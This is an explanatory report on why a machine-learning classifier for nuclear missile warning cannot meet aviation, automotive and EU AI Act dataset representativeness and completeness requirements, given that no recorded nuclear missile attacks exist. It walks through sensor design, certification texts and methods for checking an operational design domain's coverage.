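# Dataset representativeness requirements and the absence of real nuclear attack data

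## What a missile-warning classifier would do

Missile warning means detecting missile launches, judging whether any of them threatens the country that runs the sensors, and telling that country's leaders in time for them to act. Satellites and radars supply the data, software turns the data into tracks, and human operators interpret the tracks. A missile-warning classifier is a machine-learning model that would do part of this interpretation. It would sort sensor data, or events that other software has extracted from the data, into attack and non-attack, or into finer types such as missile class.

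A missile-warning classifier would learn its rule from examples, but there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack. The only nuclear attacks in history were the two bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has ever attacked another with a nuclear-armed missile, so no warning sensor has recorded such an attack. All the archived events are benign in the sense that they are not nuclear attacks. They include test launches, space launches, sunlight on cloud, and even conventional missiles fired in war. Aviation and automotive rules for machine learning require training and test data to cover the conditions in which a system will operate, in the right proportions. It is difficult to judge a dataset against such requirements when one of its two classes is empty.

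### How sensors detect a launch

A large rocket motor gives off intense infrared radiation for the few minutes it burns, and a satellite in high orbit can detect it. The main American constellation of these satellites is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Software on the ground links successive detections of a hot spot into a track, which gives the spot's position and brightness at each moment. Most of the signal disappears when the motor burns out.

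Ground radars supply the next piece of evidence. They send out radio pulses and time the echoes, so they can detect a missile only once it has climbed above their horizon, often minutes after the satellites have reported it. But they measure its position and speed directly, which gives a trajectory and a likely area of impact.

Much of the public information about how the United States combines the two comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under freedom-of-information law. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, goes through the text point by point (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). The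 2011 procedures relied partly on the Defense Support Program, a 1970s-era satellite constellation. The Space Force has since retired the constellation's last two satellites, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). Hayes warns that a newer instruction may also have superseded this one, but thinks the basic design still holds.

Agreement between two types of sensor is central to that design. The American system issues an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the potential threat (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). The military calls this dual phenomenology because the sensors respond to different physical phenomena, one to heat and the other to reflected radio waves. Sunlight can mislead an infrared sensor without affecting a radar. Suppose, with invented numbers,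 that each type wrongly indicates a launch in one watch period out of 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same period one time in a million.

Requiring both sensor types to detect a launch delays the warning, because the radar evidence comes later, and increases missed launches. If each type misses one real launch in 100, the rule will miss about two in 100. The multiplication also assumes that the causes of false alarms are unrelated. Two satellites that view the same area from different angles (Strategic Command calls this stereo coverage) locate a missile more accurately than one, but both measure heat, so the same bright source could mislead both. The rule also requires both sensor types to cover the area. Strategic Command rates each sensor type green when it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area and red when it covers less than 25 per cent.

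### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a launch or nuclear detonation from background noise, such as aurora, solar glare and interference, and from satellites already known to be in orbit. Discrimination means using characteristics such as heading and location to separate detected events that threaten American interests from those that do not. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer or voice, with the details of who, what, when and where needed to make a decision.

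For each role, Strategic Command describes an adjustable trade-off between performance and the number of anomalous reports. Operators can change the balance, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Setting a classifier's threshold involves a similar trade-off. A setting that reduces misses (attacks the system fails to report) will usually increase false alarms (benign events it reports as attacks), and vice versa.

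The three roles do not include attack assessment, the judgement that detected launches amount to an attack, with its size, origin and targets. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, makes that judgement, and Strategic Command takes over if the responsible commander cannot provide it. The distinction matters for labelling data because a missile event can count as a threat without being part of an attack. The instruction defines a "missile threat" as any missile event that could threaten North America, the sea within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies. A test missile on a heading that appears threatening might temporarily meet that definition. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly argues that an AI system may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political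 and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat.

Some of that context is mundane, such as the launch schedule. Strategic Command uses the schedule to put planned domestic and cooperative launches in separate categories, based on whether its sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. A classifier that received only the infrared track would not have this information.

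### Two standards of error

The acceptable number of false reports depends on who receives them. Theatre warning serves commanders within a region, whose forces may have only minutes before a short-range missile arrives and lose little by taking shelter unnecessarily. Those commanders adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, accepting more false reports so that warnings go out by the fastest route.

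Strategic warning goes to the president and can bear on a decision to use nuclear weapons. Strategic Command says there is "little room for error" in such warning, and the information must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Hayes considers it unrealistic to demand unambiguous information, because real-world information is normally degraded when it arrives, and a procedure that assumes otherwise may mislead the people who follow it. The demand also seems inconsistent with the admission that anomalous reports will never disappear.

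The two kinds of warning share satellites and ground stations, so their records may well end up in the same archive, but they should not be pooled in a dataset as if they were alike. The theatre rules define a "false report" as one about an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and a "mission failure" as a qualifying missile event that the operator did not release. Both terms describe errors in reporting launches, so a correctly reported test launch counts as a success, although reporting it as an attack would be a false alarm. The release procedure also varies. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to send a theatre report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one, which removes a guard against accidental reports when they would be most dangerous.

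### How a classifier learns, and how its builders measure it

Most classifiers come from supervised learning, which derives a decision rule from labelled examples. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 infrared events. For each one, an analyst has recorded the brightness, duration and speed of the hot spot and labelled the event as a launch (100 events) or something else (900 events). The builders divide the archive at random into three parts.

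- The training set, 600 events, fits the model. The algorithm gives each event a score, compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the weight it places on each measurement so as to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times.
- The validation set, 200 events, tunes it. The builders use these events to choose the score above which the model will report a launch. A low threshold gives few misses and many false alarms.
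- The test set, the last 200, measures the finished model. Nobody has used these events for fitting or tuning, so they stand in for events that the model has yet to meet.

Suppose the test set contains 20 launches and 180 other events, and the model classifies 19 of the launches and nine of the other events as launches. It has missed one launch in 20 (5 per cent) and raised a false alarm on nine of the 180 other events (also 5 per cent). Of the 28 events it classified as launches, 19 were launches.

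That last figure will not hold in operational use. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that US personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. At that ratio, the same model, with the same 5 per cent error rates, would produce about 60 false reports for each real launch. Only the mix of events has changed, so it matters that a test set has the right proportions of real launches and false alarms.

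Now suppose the builders want the model to recognise nuclear attacks. None of the 1,000 events in the archive was a nuclear attack, so they relabel all of them as non-attack. A rule that never reports an attack then fits the training set perfectly and scores 100 per cent on the test set, with no false alarms. Its miss rate is undefined because the test set contains no attacks, and more recordings of benign events would not change that.

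### Where a learned component could sit, and what is public

A learned component could enter the warning chain at several stages, some of which have much more usable data than others. Detection has the most. The clearest public example is a filter for false tracks that Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. It assesses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and marks the track as real or false. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event. Reim gives the same reduction in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*.

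An 80 per cent cut would still leave some 240 false tracks for each real one. Sodders does not report how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, or whether the study tested the filter on tracks it had not been trained on. If the tracks had the operational mix, only about 83 were real, so the claim that the filter lost no real events is based on about 83 cases. The operational ratio also implies five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where crews operate the satellites. The two sources must be counting different things, and anyone using public figures to set the proportions of a dataset would have to find out what each of them counted.

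Northrop trained the filter on real-world data and leaves the decision to the operator. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would flag a track that did not look like a real missile and present it to a person. He also said that developers must add new weapons to the training scenarios as countries field them. The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by early 2025 but does not appear to have announced that it did. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still treats the filter's success as an open question. Space Operations Command did accept a larger change to the ground software, new mission data processing for the infrared satellites, on 23 September 2025. In its announcement, Space Systems Command, which bought the new software, promised better sensor processing and faster threat detection but did not mention machine learning.

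For later steps in the chain, the public record consists mostly of proposals. For discrimination, Agahi describes a system that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and another that would look for unusual sensor readings as a sign of faulty equipment. For the step from discrimination to notification, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies in September 2026 for software to fuse video, satellite imagery, radar data and intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score attached. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and could send the alerts to an analyst or into an automated workflow (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The request covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear warning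 specifically.

Official statements are broader and vaguer. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and would keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. He also spoke of a gap still to bridge before the nuclear systems architecture could adopt AI. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) quotes the testimony. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has already begun, but they say they inferred much of this from unclassified hints.

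Less is documented outside the United States. According to Saalman, a Chinese state aerospace company began work in 2015 on deep learning for target recognition and on combining data from several radars, and the air force's early-warning academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles. India's official documents on military AI largely avoid discussing nuclear uses.

As publicly described, none of these programmes uses a model for attack assessment. The false-track filter can learn from recorded launches because it has to tell launches from noise, and there are many examples of both. A model for attack assessment would need examples of attacks. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report a common concern that history contains too few nuclear crises, let alone attacks, to train AI systems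 effectively.

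## What aviation and automotive rules require of a dataset

Civil aviation and the car industry have spent years working out what data a safety-critical learned component needs. Their rules are a good yardstick for a missile warning dataset because they give written requirements that data must meet before lives depend on a model. However, neither industry designed its rules for missile warning, and no law extends them to nuclear forces.

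The most complete guidance for aviation comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU. Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at two levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. A warning classifier that marked suspicious tracks for an operator would be at Level 1. The guidance centres on learning assurance, the planned steps that show a learned component meets its requirements and generalises, meaning it performs about as well on new inputs as it did in development.

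### What the authority approves

Aviation authorities approve products, such as an aircraft or a piece of cockpit equipment. They do not certify datasets, but the dataset is part of the evidence for a product's approval. Its builders record each version and change, and verify it against written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that certification applies to safety-critical systems and components, and that industry standards help developers produce the evidence for it.

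*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how Collins Aerospace worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA handles such new technology through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance. Collins described the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it should work. Collins also explained how it had collected and curated the datasets, how it had trained the network, and how the network had performed in tests. The two sides then agreed on a method for showing that such evidence satisfies the airworthiness rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is an insider's account. The agreement covers only the altitude function and does not make the data acceptable for any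 other use.

A dataset can therefore be adequate for one product and useless for another. An archive of infrared tracks might help get a false-track filter like Northrop Grumman's approved, but be worthless as evidence for an attack classifier. Reviewers need to know the function, the ODD and the required performance before they can judge a dataset.

Regulators disagree about how much the development process should count. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about a draft industry standard because it emphasises the process over evaluation of the finished model. But the FAA agrees with the European authorities that the data must cover the domain of valid inputs, and it includes this requirement, called data completeness, in its own list of characteristics for a learned model.

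### EASA's data objectives in order

An applicant, the company seeking approval, starts by defining the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), such as altitude, time of day or image brightness (objective DA-03). Werner and colleagues point out that the car industry uses "ODD" for the operating conditions of the whole system, whereas EASA calls those the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the learned component. EASA allows the component's ODD to be narrower than the system's operational domain, so builders can leave out conditions in which the model performs badly. The builders of an attack classifier cannot close their data gap this way, because the classifier has to recognize attacks.

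Objective DA-04 deals with data quality requirements, which are written, checkable demands on the dataset. EASA expects them to cover at least:

- relevance to the intended use
- the origin of the data, and traceability from there through every later operation
- the annotation (labelling) process
- format, accuracy and resolution
- protection against corruption in storage, processing and transmission
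- completeness and representativeness
- the level of independence between the training, validation and test sets

EASA's suggested means of compliance adds timeliness, or confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. A warning archive could easily fail this requirement even if its recordings are accurate and traceable, because some may come from the retired Defense Support Program satellites and show missiles that have since left service. EASA also warns of bias when the sensors used in development differ from those used in operation.

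Under DM-01, the applicant then identifies sources and collects data according to the ODD and the data quality requirements. If the applicant takes only a sample from a source, the sample must also be complete and representative.

Under DM-02, the applicant writes and reviews annotation rules and checks that the labels meet the data quality requirements, even if a contractor does the labelling. For a launch archive, the rules would have to settle ambiguous cases, such as a test missile that briefly appeared to threaten North America. Annotators could define the attack class but could not test the definition on a recorded event, so they would not know whether two analysts would apply it in the same way.

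Objectives DM-03 to DM-05 cover cleaning the data, extracting useful features and putting measurements on a common scale. EASA gives the example of radar plots missing from a trajectory, which developers may fill in, generally with a mean value, or remove. Developers may also keep, cap or remove outliers. Some of these routine operations could damage a warning archive, where the outliers may be the most valuable events. An unusual salvo of test missiles could be the nearest thing to an attack on record, and an automatic cleaning step might delete it. EASA expects the applicant to document these operations and make sure that the data still meet their requirements afterwards.

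Under DM-06 the applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets. Each should be complete and representative, with particular care taken to keep the test set independent. For safety-related applications, EASA specifies that the test set should share no data point with the other two. Read literally, that is too weak for missile warning, because two satellites can record the same launch from different angles. If one recording went into the training set and the other into the test set, the sets would share no data point, but the model would be tested on a launch it was trained on. Splitting the archive by launch, or even by test campaign, would be safer.

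The applicant verifies the data throughout this process (DM-07). To check completeness, the applicant must establish that the dataset covers the ODD, for instance by counting the data points in each cell of a grid of operating conditions. No single method is enough. MLEAP, a project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, studied this question. EASA concluded from its results that applicants must assess completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert work and judgement. A major difficulty is finding reliable information about how often each phenomenon occurs in the ODD.

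EASA defines representative data as "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled" from the input space. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) puts this more clearly, saying that the data should follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. Despite the word "uniformly", the definition does not call for equal numbers of every kind of event. EASA also wants applicants to set requirements for the checking technique before choosing it, so that they do not justify the choice afterwards. A later objective, DM-08, is to confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD.

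A warning archive could be representative of the past but still incomplete. A random sample of everything that warning sensors have ever recorded would contain no nuclear attacks, because none has occurred in that time. A statistical comparison with the operational record would therefore find nothing wrong. The sample would still be incomplete because the operational design domain (ODD) of an attack classifier has to include attacks. To make the sample representative of a future that might include an attack, somebody would have to prescribe a frequency for nuclear attacks, and there is no record to base it on.

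EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for a generalisation bound, which limits how far a model's error rate in operation can differ from its error rate in development. The bound assumes that the data came from the input space in which the model will operate. A bound calculated from benign events alone therefore gives no information about how often the model would miss a real attack.

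### The permission to use synthetic data

Under DM-01, EASA allows applicants to address an incomplete or unrepresentative dataset by altering real examples, such as by rotating or cropping an image, or by adding synthetic data. The synthetic data can come from models, virtual sensors or digital twins, which are detailed software replicas of physical systems.

Any synthetic data must meet the same data quality requirements as the rest of the dataset, so the applicant has to be able to trace each simulated example to its source and reproduce the steps that produced it. EASA's guidance is stricter for the test set, which should be "ideally collected from real data", with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate. EASA gives the example of data at or beyond the flight envelope, the limits of speed, altitude and load within which an aircraft can fly safely.

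EASA's example of flight just outside the envelope is its closest to the missile-warning problem, since nobody wants to collect much real data there. But engineers who simulate such flight can check the simulator against recordings of the same aircraft just inside the envelope. In a missile-warning dataset, every attack would be simulated, with no real examples to complement. This objection is weaker for narrower tasks. A classifier that identified missile classes could learn from recorded test launches, with simulation supplying the missing viewing angles and weather, which looks much more like the use EASA had in mind.

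EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models, which are learned components that approximate another model, usually one that needs more computation. Their test sets can consist entirely of output from a high-fidelity model. A likely reason can be seen in ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots using precalculated data. Werner and colleagues explain that these data are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware, so developers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. The precalculated data define the right answer, so there is no better source of test examples.

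The builders of a warning classifier might try to use this exception by defining its function as reproducing the outputs of an attack simulator. They could then show very close agreement without any real attack data, but this would show only that the classifier was about as good as the simulator. How well models trained on simulated sensor data perform on recorded data is a separate empirical question.

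### The proposed rule and the draft standard

EASA is turning its guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal sets out new, technology-independent requirements rather than adapting existing ones. For now, they form a generic framework. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to the regulations of each aviation domain.

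The main change for the data requirements would be their legal standing. An applicant now uses the *Concept Paper* to anticipate what EASA will want. Once EASA adopts the specifications, an applicant would have to meet them or justify an alternative. EASA had not adopted them by September 2026, when a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities still described the NPA as a proposal (EASA, 2026). The paper also suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. The builders of an attack classifier would struggle to answer the question about validation evidence.

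In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper* and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

An industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is supposed to supply the working detail. The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing it jointly. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) notes that authorities should recognise it as a means of compliance, so developers could follow it to show that a product met the rules. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to its slides (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025)). The standard is running late, and in late October 2026 the web page for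 *WG-114*, EUROCAE's half of the committee, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only supervised learning that takes place offline, before the product enters service. This rules out an obvious workaround for the missing attack examples: training a model on unlabelled benign events and having it flag anything unusual. EASA addresses unsupervised learning in the *Concept Paper* but still expects a labelled test set. Builders could train an anomaly detector without attack examples, but they would need them to measure how many attacks it misses.

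The first edition will also be limited to assurance level C and below. Aviation grades components by the worst effect of their failure, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). If the hazard assessment assigns a level above C, developers cannot use the standard, a limit SAE International and EUROCAE describe as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will likewise refuse learned components at levels A and B at first, and that a component does not get a lower level because it is a small part of a larger system. The Collins altitude network was at level D.

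A component whose failure could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch would presumably belong at level A, if the scale covered such a failure. Its defenders could argue that a hazard assessment should account for the human operator and the second type of sensor that stand between one wrong output and a decision. This argument has some force for a filter that only marks tracks and leaves the decision to the operator, but much less for a model that sends leaders a warning that an attack is under way. The standard could not be used for such a model even if the dataset were perfect.

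Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, using special conditions for individual projects. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no certification process existed for AI-based systems in aviation. The two statements are compatible because an authority can approve a single project before it has a standing process.

### The dataset life cycle for cars

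The main text for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a document that needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Gaps in training data usually lead to ISO 21448 hazards, because no component has failed but the training data didn't include the situation.

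Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as an engineered item with its own life cycle. Developers write requirements for the dataset, design it, and implement it by collecting and labelling data. They then verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it serves its intended purpose, and maintain it as conditions change. Alongside these steps, they carry out a dataset safety analysis to find shortcomings in the data that could lead the model to violate a safety requirement, and decide what to do about each one.

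Suppose a carmaker is training a camera system to detect pedestrians. The team starts from the hazard that the car does not brake for a person on an unlit road. Working backwards, it finds that the training images include very few people in dark clothing on wet roads at night. It writes a requirement for 2,000 such images showing at least 200 different people, none of whom may appear in both the training and test sets. The team stages the scenes on a closed track and verifies the dataset by counting images and people. During validation, the retrained model fails to detect people pushing bicycles, which the requirement did not mention, so the team revises the requirement and collects more images.

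The team could start the same way for a warning classifier, with the hazards of a missed attack and a false alarm. It would immediately notice that attack examples are missing. It would also find less obvious gaps, perhaps too few recordings of several launches at once or of launches seen through heavy cloud. Listing each gap with its hazard is more useful than just stating that attack data do not exist, because test launches might fill some of the gaps. But a state can stage only test launches, whereas the carmaker can stage every scene on its list.

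### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is law, but its wording on data is looser than EASA's. Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems, which include certain safety components of products and certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and representative enough for it. The data must also be complete and without errors "to the best extent possible". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the current wording.

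The phrase "to the best extent possible" qualifies only the demands for error-free and complete data. A dataset with no attack examples must still be relevant and sufficiently representative, even though nobody can record such examples. Providers must also identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them, so the legislators evidently expected such gaps. Osborne Clarke's copy includes two further provisions that would matter for a warning dataset. Several datasets can meet the criteria in combination, and the data must take account of the geographical and functional setting in which the system will operate. The second provision would be a difficulty for an archive of launches from test ranges, because an attack would come from operational silos, submarines or mobile launchers. The quality criteria do not mention synthetic data.

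These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

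Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to cars or to the aviation products listed in Section B of Annex I. The Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed rules for those sectors. In aviation, NPA 2025-07 starts that process, so the requirement for representative data would apply to aircraft manufacturers through EASA's rules.

### Which texts bind, and whom

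| Text | Latest known standing | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EASA *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 | Guidance (March 2024), which EASA says is not definitive | Nobody by law, though EASA can draw on it when setting conditions for a project |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal (September 2026) | Nobody yet |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft (October 2026) | Nobody; once recognised, it would be one accepted way to show compliance |
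| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification (December 2024) | Nobody by law, though a contract can require it |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, with duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU, with cars and listed aviation products covered through sector rules |

None of these texts governs a nuclear force. The AI Act does not apply to systems that organisations market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Osborne Clarke's copy), and it leaves member states' national security powers untouched. The word "exclusively" could matter if a company sold the same hot-spot detector to fire services and an air force, because the exemption would cover only the military use. EU aviation law excludes aircraft engaged in military activities, and ISO/PAS 8800 is about road vehicles. The American warning system is outside EU law.

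A nuclear command could still adopt EASA's objectives voluntarily. It would then need someone outside the programme to take EASA's place, with the clearance to inspect the data, the expertise to understand them and the power to refuse approval. EASA advises other aviation authorities to decide what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts require independent assessment. If the archive is classified, arranging that access may be harder than writing the data quality requirements.

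## Writing down the operational domain and testing a dataset against it

An assessor with access to the archive still needs an operational design domain (ODD) to measure it against. The builders should write down the ODD before they look at how many launches they have, because afterwards they will be tempted to shrink it to fit the data. EASA requires an ODD and checks on the dataset, but Werner and colleagues point out that it does not prescribe tools or methods for meeting its objectives. Much of the procedure therefore comes from researchers and from ordinary statistics.

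### Parameters, ranges and frequencies

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD as a list of parameters, the range of values each may take and, where relevant, how often the values occur over a given period. Some parameters are environmental, such as weather, and some are operational, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. Others cover system health, meaning whether the component must keep working when a sensor has failed or worn.

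For launch warning, the environmental parameters would include the launch region, missile class, sun position and cloud cover. The angle from which a satellite views the launch would be an operational parameter. Whether a radar is down for maintenance would be a system health parameter, which is easy to overlook because it is unrelated to missiles.

Werner and colleagues set out an order for producing such a list. The developers first describe the users and their tasks, including scenarios in which the system is outside its designed conditions and has to fall back on something else. Next they write down the operating conditions of the whole system, and then they divide its functions to identify which ones a learned component will perform. After that, they write the component's ODD, which has to be more detailed than the system-level description and contain distributions as well as ranges.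 Finally, they use the ODD to help choose the model's inputs. The order matters because two components of the same warning system can need quite different lists. For example, an attack classifier has to account for the number of missiles in a salvo, which a false-track filter can ignore.

Kaakai and colleagues use a learned component for take-off to show how an ODD can be flawed. Its ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the component could operate outside its ODD. There are also too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above, and the surrounding software must handle lower altitudes.

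A warning classifier restricted to small salvoes in the same way would contribute nothing in the case that matters most.

A range check will also miss some bad data. Kaakai and colleagues use "inlier" for an error that lands inside the domain. For example, if someone logs a launch in local time instead of universal time, the computed position of the sun will be wrong, but the record will look normal. They use "novelty" for data that seem to be inside the domain only because the list lacks a parameter. A nuclear attack could be novelty in this sense. A single missile fired in an attack might match a test launch from the same silo on every parameter an infrared sensor can measure, so a range check would not flag it.

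### Counting the cells

To test completeness, the assessor divides each parameter into bands, treats every combination of bands as a cell, and counts the recorded events in each cell. This becomes difficult because the number of cells grows quickly as parameters and bands are added. This invented grid for launch warning has only six parameters, none very finely divided.

| Parameter | Bands | Cells so far |
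|---|---|---|
| Launch region | 20 | 20 |
| Missile class | 12 | 240 |
| Sun position | 12 | 2,880 |
| Cloud state | 4 | 11,520 |
| Viewing geometry | 6 | 69,120 |
| Salvo size | 6 | 414,720 |

Suppose the archive holds 3,000 launch events, counting a salvo as one event. If every event fell in a different cell, they would fill 0.7 per cent of the grid. The actual share would be lower, because test ranges repeatedly launch the same types of missile from the same places.

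Suppose also that the largest salvo band is "more than 500 missiles" and that the archive contains no such salvo. All 69,120 cells in that band, a sixth of the domain, are then empty. This gap is separate from the lack of attack examples, because those cells have no benign events either. The grid describes launch conditions but not whether the launch was an attack. Adding that label doubles the grid to 829,440 cells, and all 414,720 attack cells are empty, including those for a single missile on a clear day.

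The grid also understates the number of conditions the builders have to cover. It has no parameter for system health, and adding one with three values (all sensors working, one out, several out) would triple the number of cells. It assumes that a salvo comes from one region, but an attack might come from several at once. There are 1,048,575 possible combinations of 20 regions, even without counting missile classes or weather.

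Builders can make the same archive look more complete by drawing wider bands. Merging the 12 sun positions into six bands halves the number of cells without adding a launch. The assessor should therefore ask for a physical reason for each boundary. If glare affects the sensor only when the sun is within a few degrees of its line of sight, a band 30 degrees wide would hide the condition the grid is supposed to test.

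Some empty cells describe impossible events, such as a submarine-launched missile from a landlocked region, and the builders can remove them. Again, they should give a physical reason. A lack of recorded examples is not enough, because an attack has never been recorded either.

Counting also depends on complete records. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, illustrates this with the passenger list of the *Titanic*, a common practice dataset. Only 8 per cent of its values are missing, but 79 per cent of the passengers have at least one gap in their record. A launch archive could have the same problem. If nobody noted the cloud cover for older events, for example, the assessor could not assign those events to a cell, however good the infrared recordings were.

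### Finding gaps without reading every cell

Nobody can review 414,720 cells one at a time. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, which carried out MLEAP for EASA, tried several ways to summarise gaps. They practised on small public datasets and then turned to three aviation tasks:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft
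- reproducing the decisions of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones

One method searches for the broadest combinations of values that have too few examples. In the launch grid, it would return a single pattern, "largest salvo, anything else", instead of listing 69,120 empty cells. The assessor sets the minimum number of examples. Raising it tends to make the reported patterns broader, and if it exceeded the size of the whole archive, the search would return one pattern that covers everything. The search can be slow because the six parameters produce 869,505 possible patterns when each can also be left unspecified.

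EASA's contractors searched the speech data by the speaker's gender, role and accent. The scarcest pairs of attributes were female gender with an Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accent. The team used this result to identify where to test the model more closely, although many recordings had no label for the speaker's role. The method was not useful for the aircraft photographs because they had too little descriptive information. It was unnecessary for ACAS Xu, whose data already cover every possible input.

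Following the same idea, a more realistic target for a launch archive would be to record each pair of values at least once, such as each missile class under each cloud state, rather than to fill every cell. The grid contains 1,412 such pairs, so 3,000 events might cover most of them. But 54 of the pairs involve the largest salvo band and would remain empty. Covering pairs also does not show how the model behaves when three or four difficult conditions occur together.

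Projection methods help when each event has hundreds of measurements and there is no obvious way to divide them into bands. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted combinations of measurements along which the data vary most. The assessor plots every event on the first two combinations and looks for empty areas and tight clusters, which may be signs of incomplete data but do not prove it.

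The MLEAP trials show how hard such plots can be to read. The contractors expected the ACAS Xu data to form an even cloud, because the dataset was supposed to be complete, but they got vertical stripes with clear gaps. Each of the eight inputs took only five to 41 distinct values, which probably explains the stripes, but the team still called the result inconclusive. The first component also accounted for all of the variation, so the second axis added nothing. That can happen when one input has a much larger numerical range than the rest, and the team noted that it still had to check the scaling.

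The photographs of lightning damage are closer to the missile-warning problem because there were only 37: 28 for training, six for validation and three for testing. On the PCA plot they formed one tight cluster and a thin scatter of other points. The team could not tell whether the photographs were a poor sample of a small range of damage or a few points from a very large one. After the team added 20 altered copies of each example, the points spread evenly over a much larger area. The contractors took this as a sign that completeness had improved.

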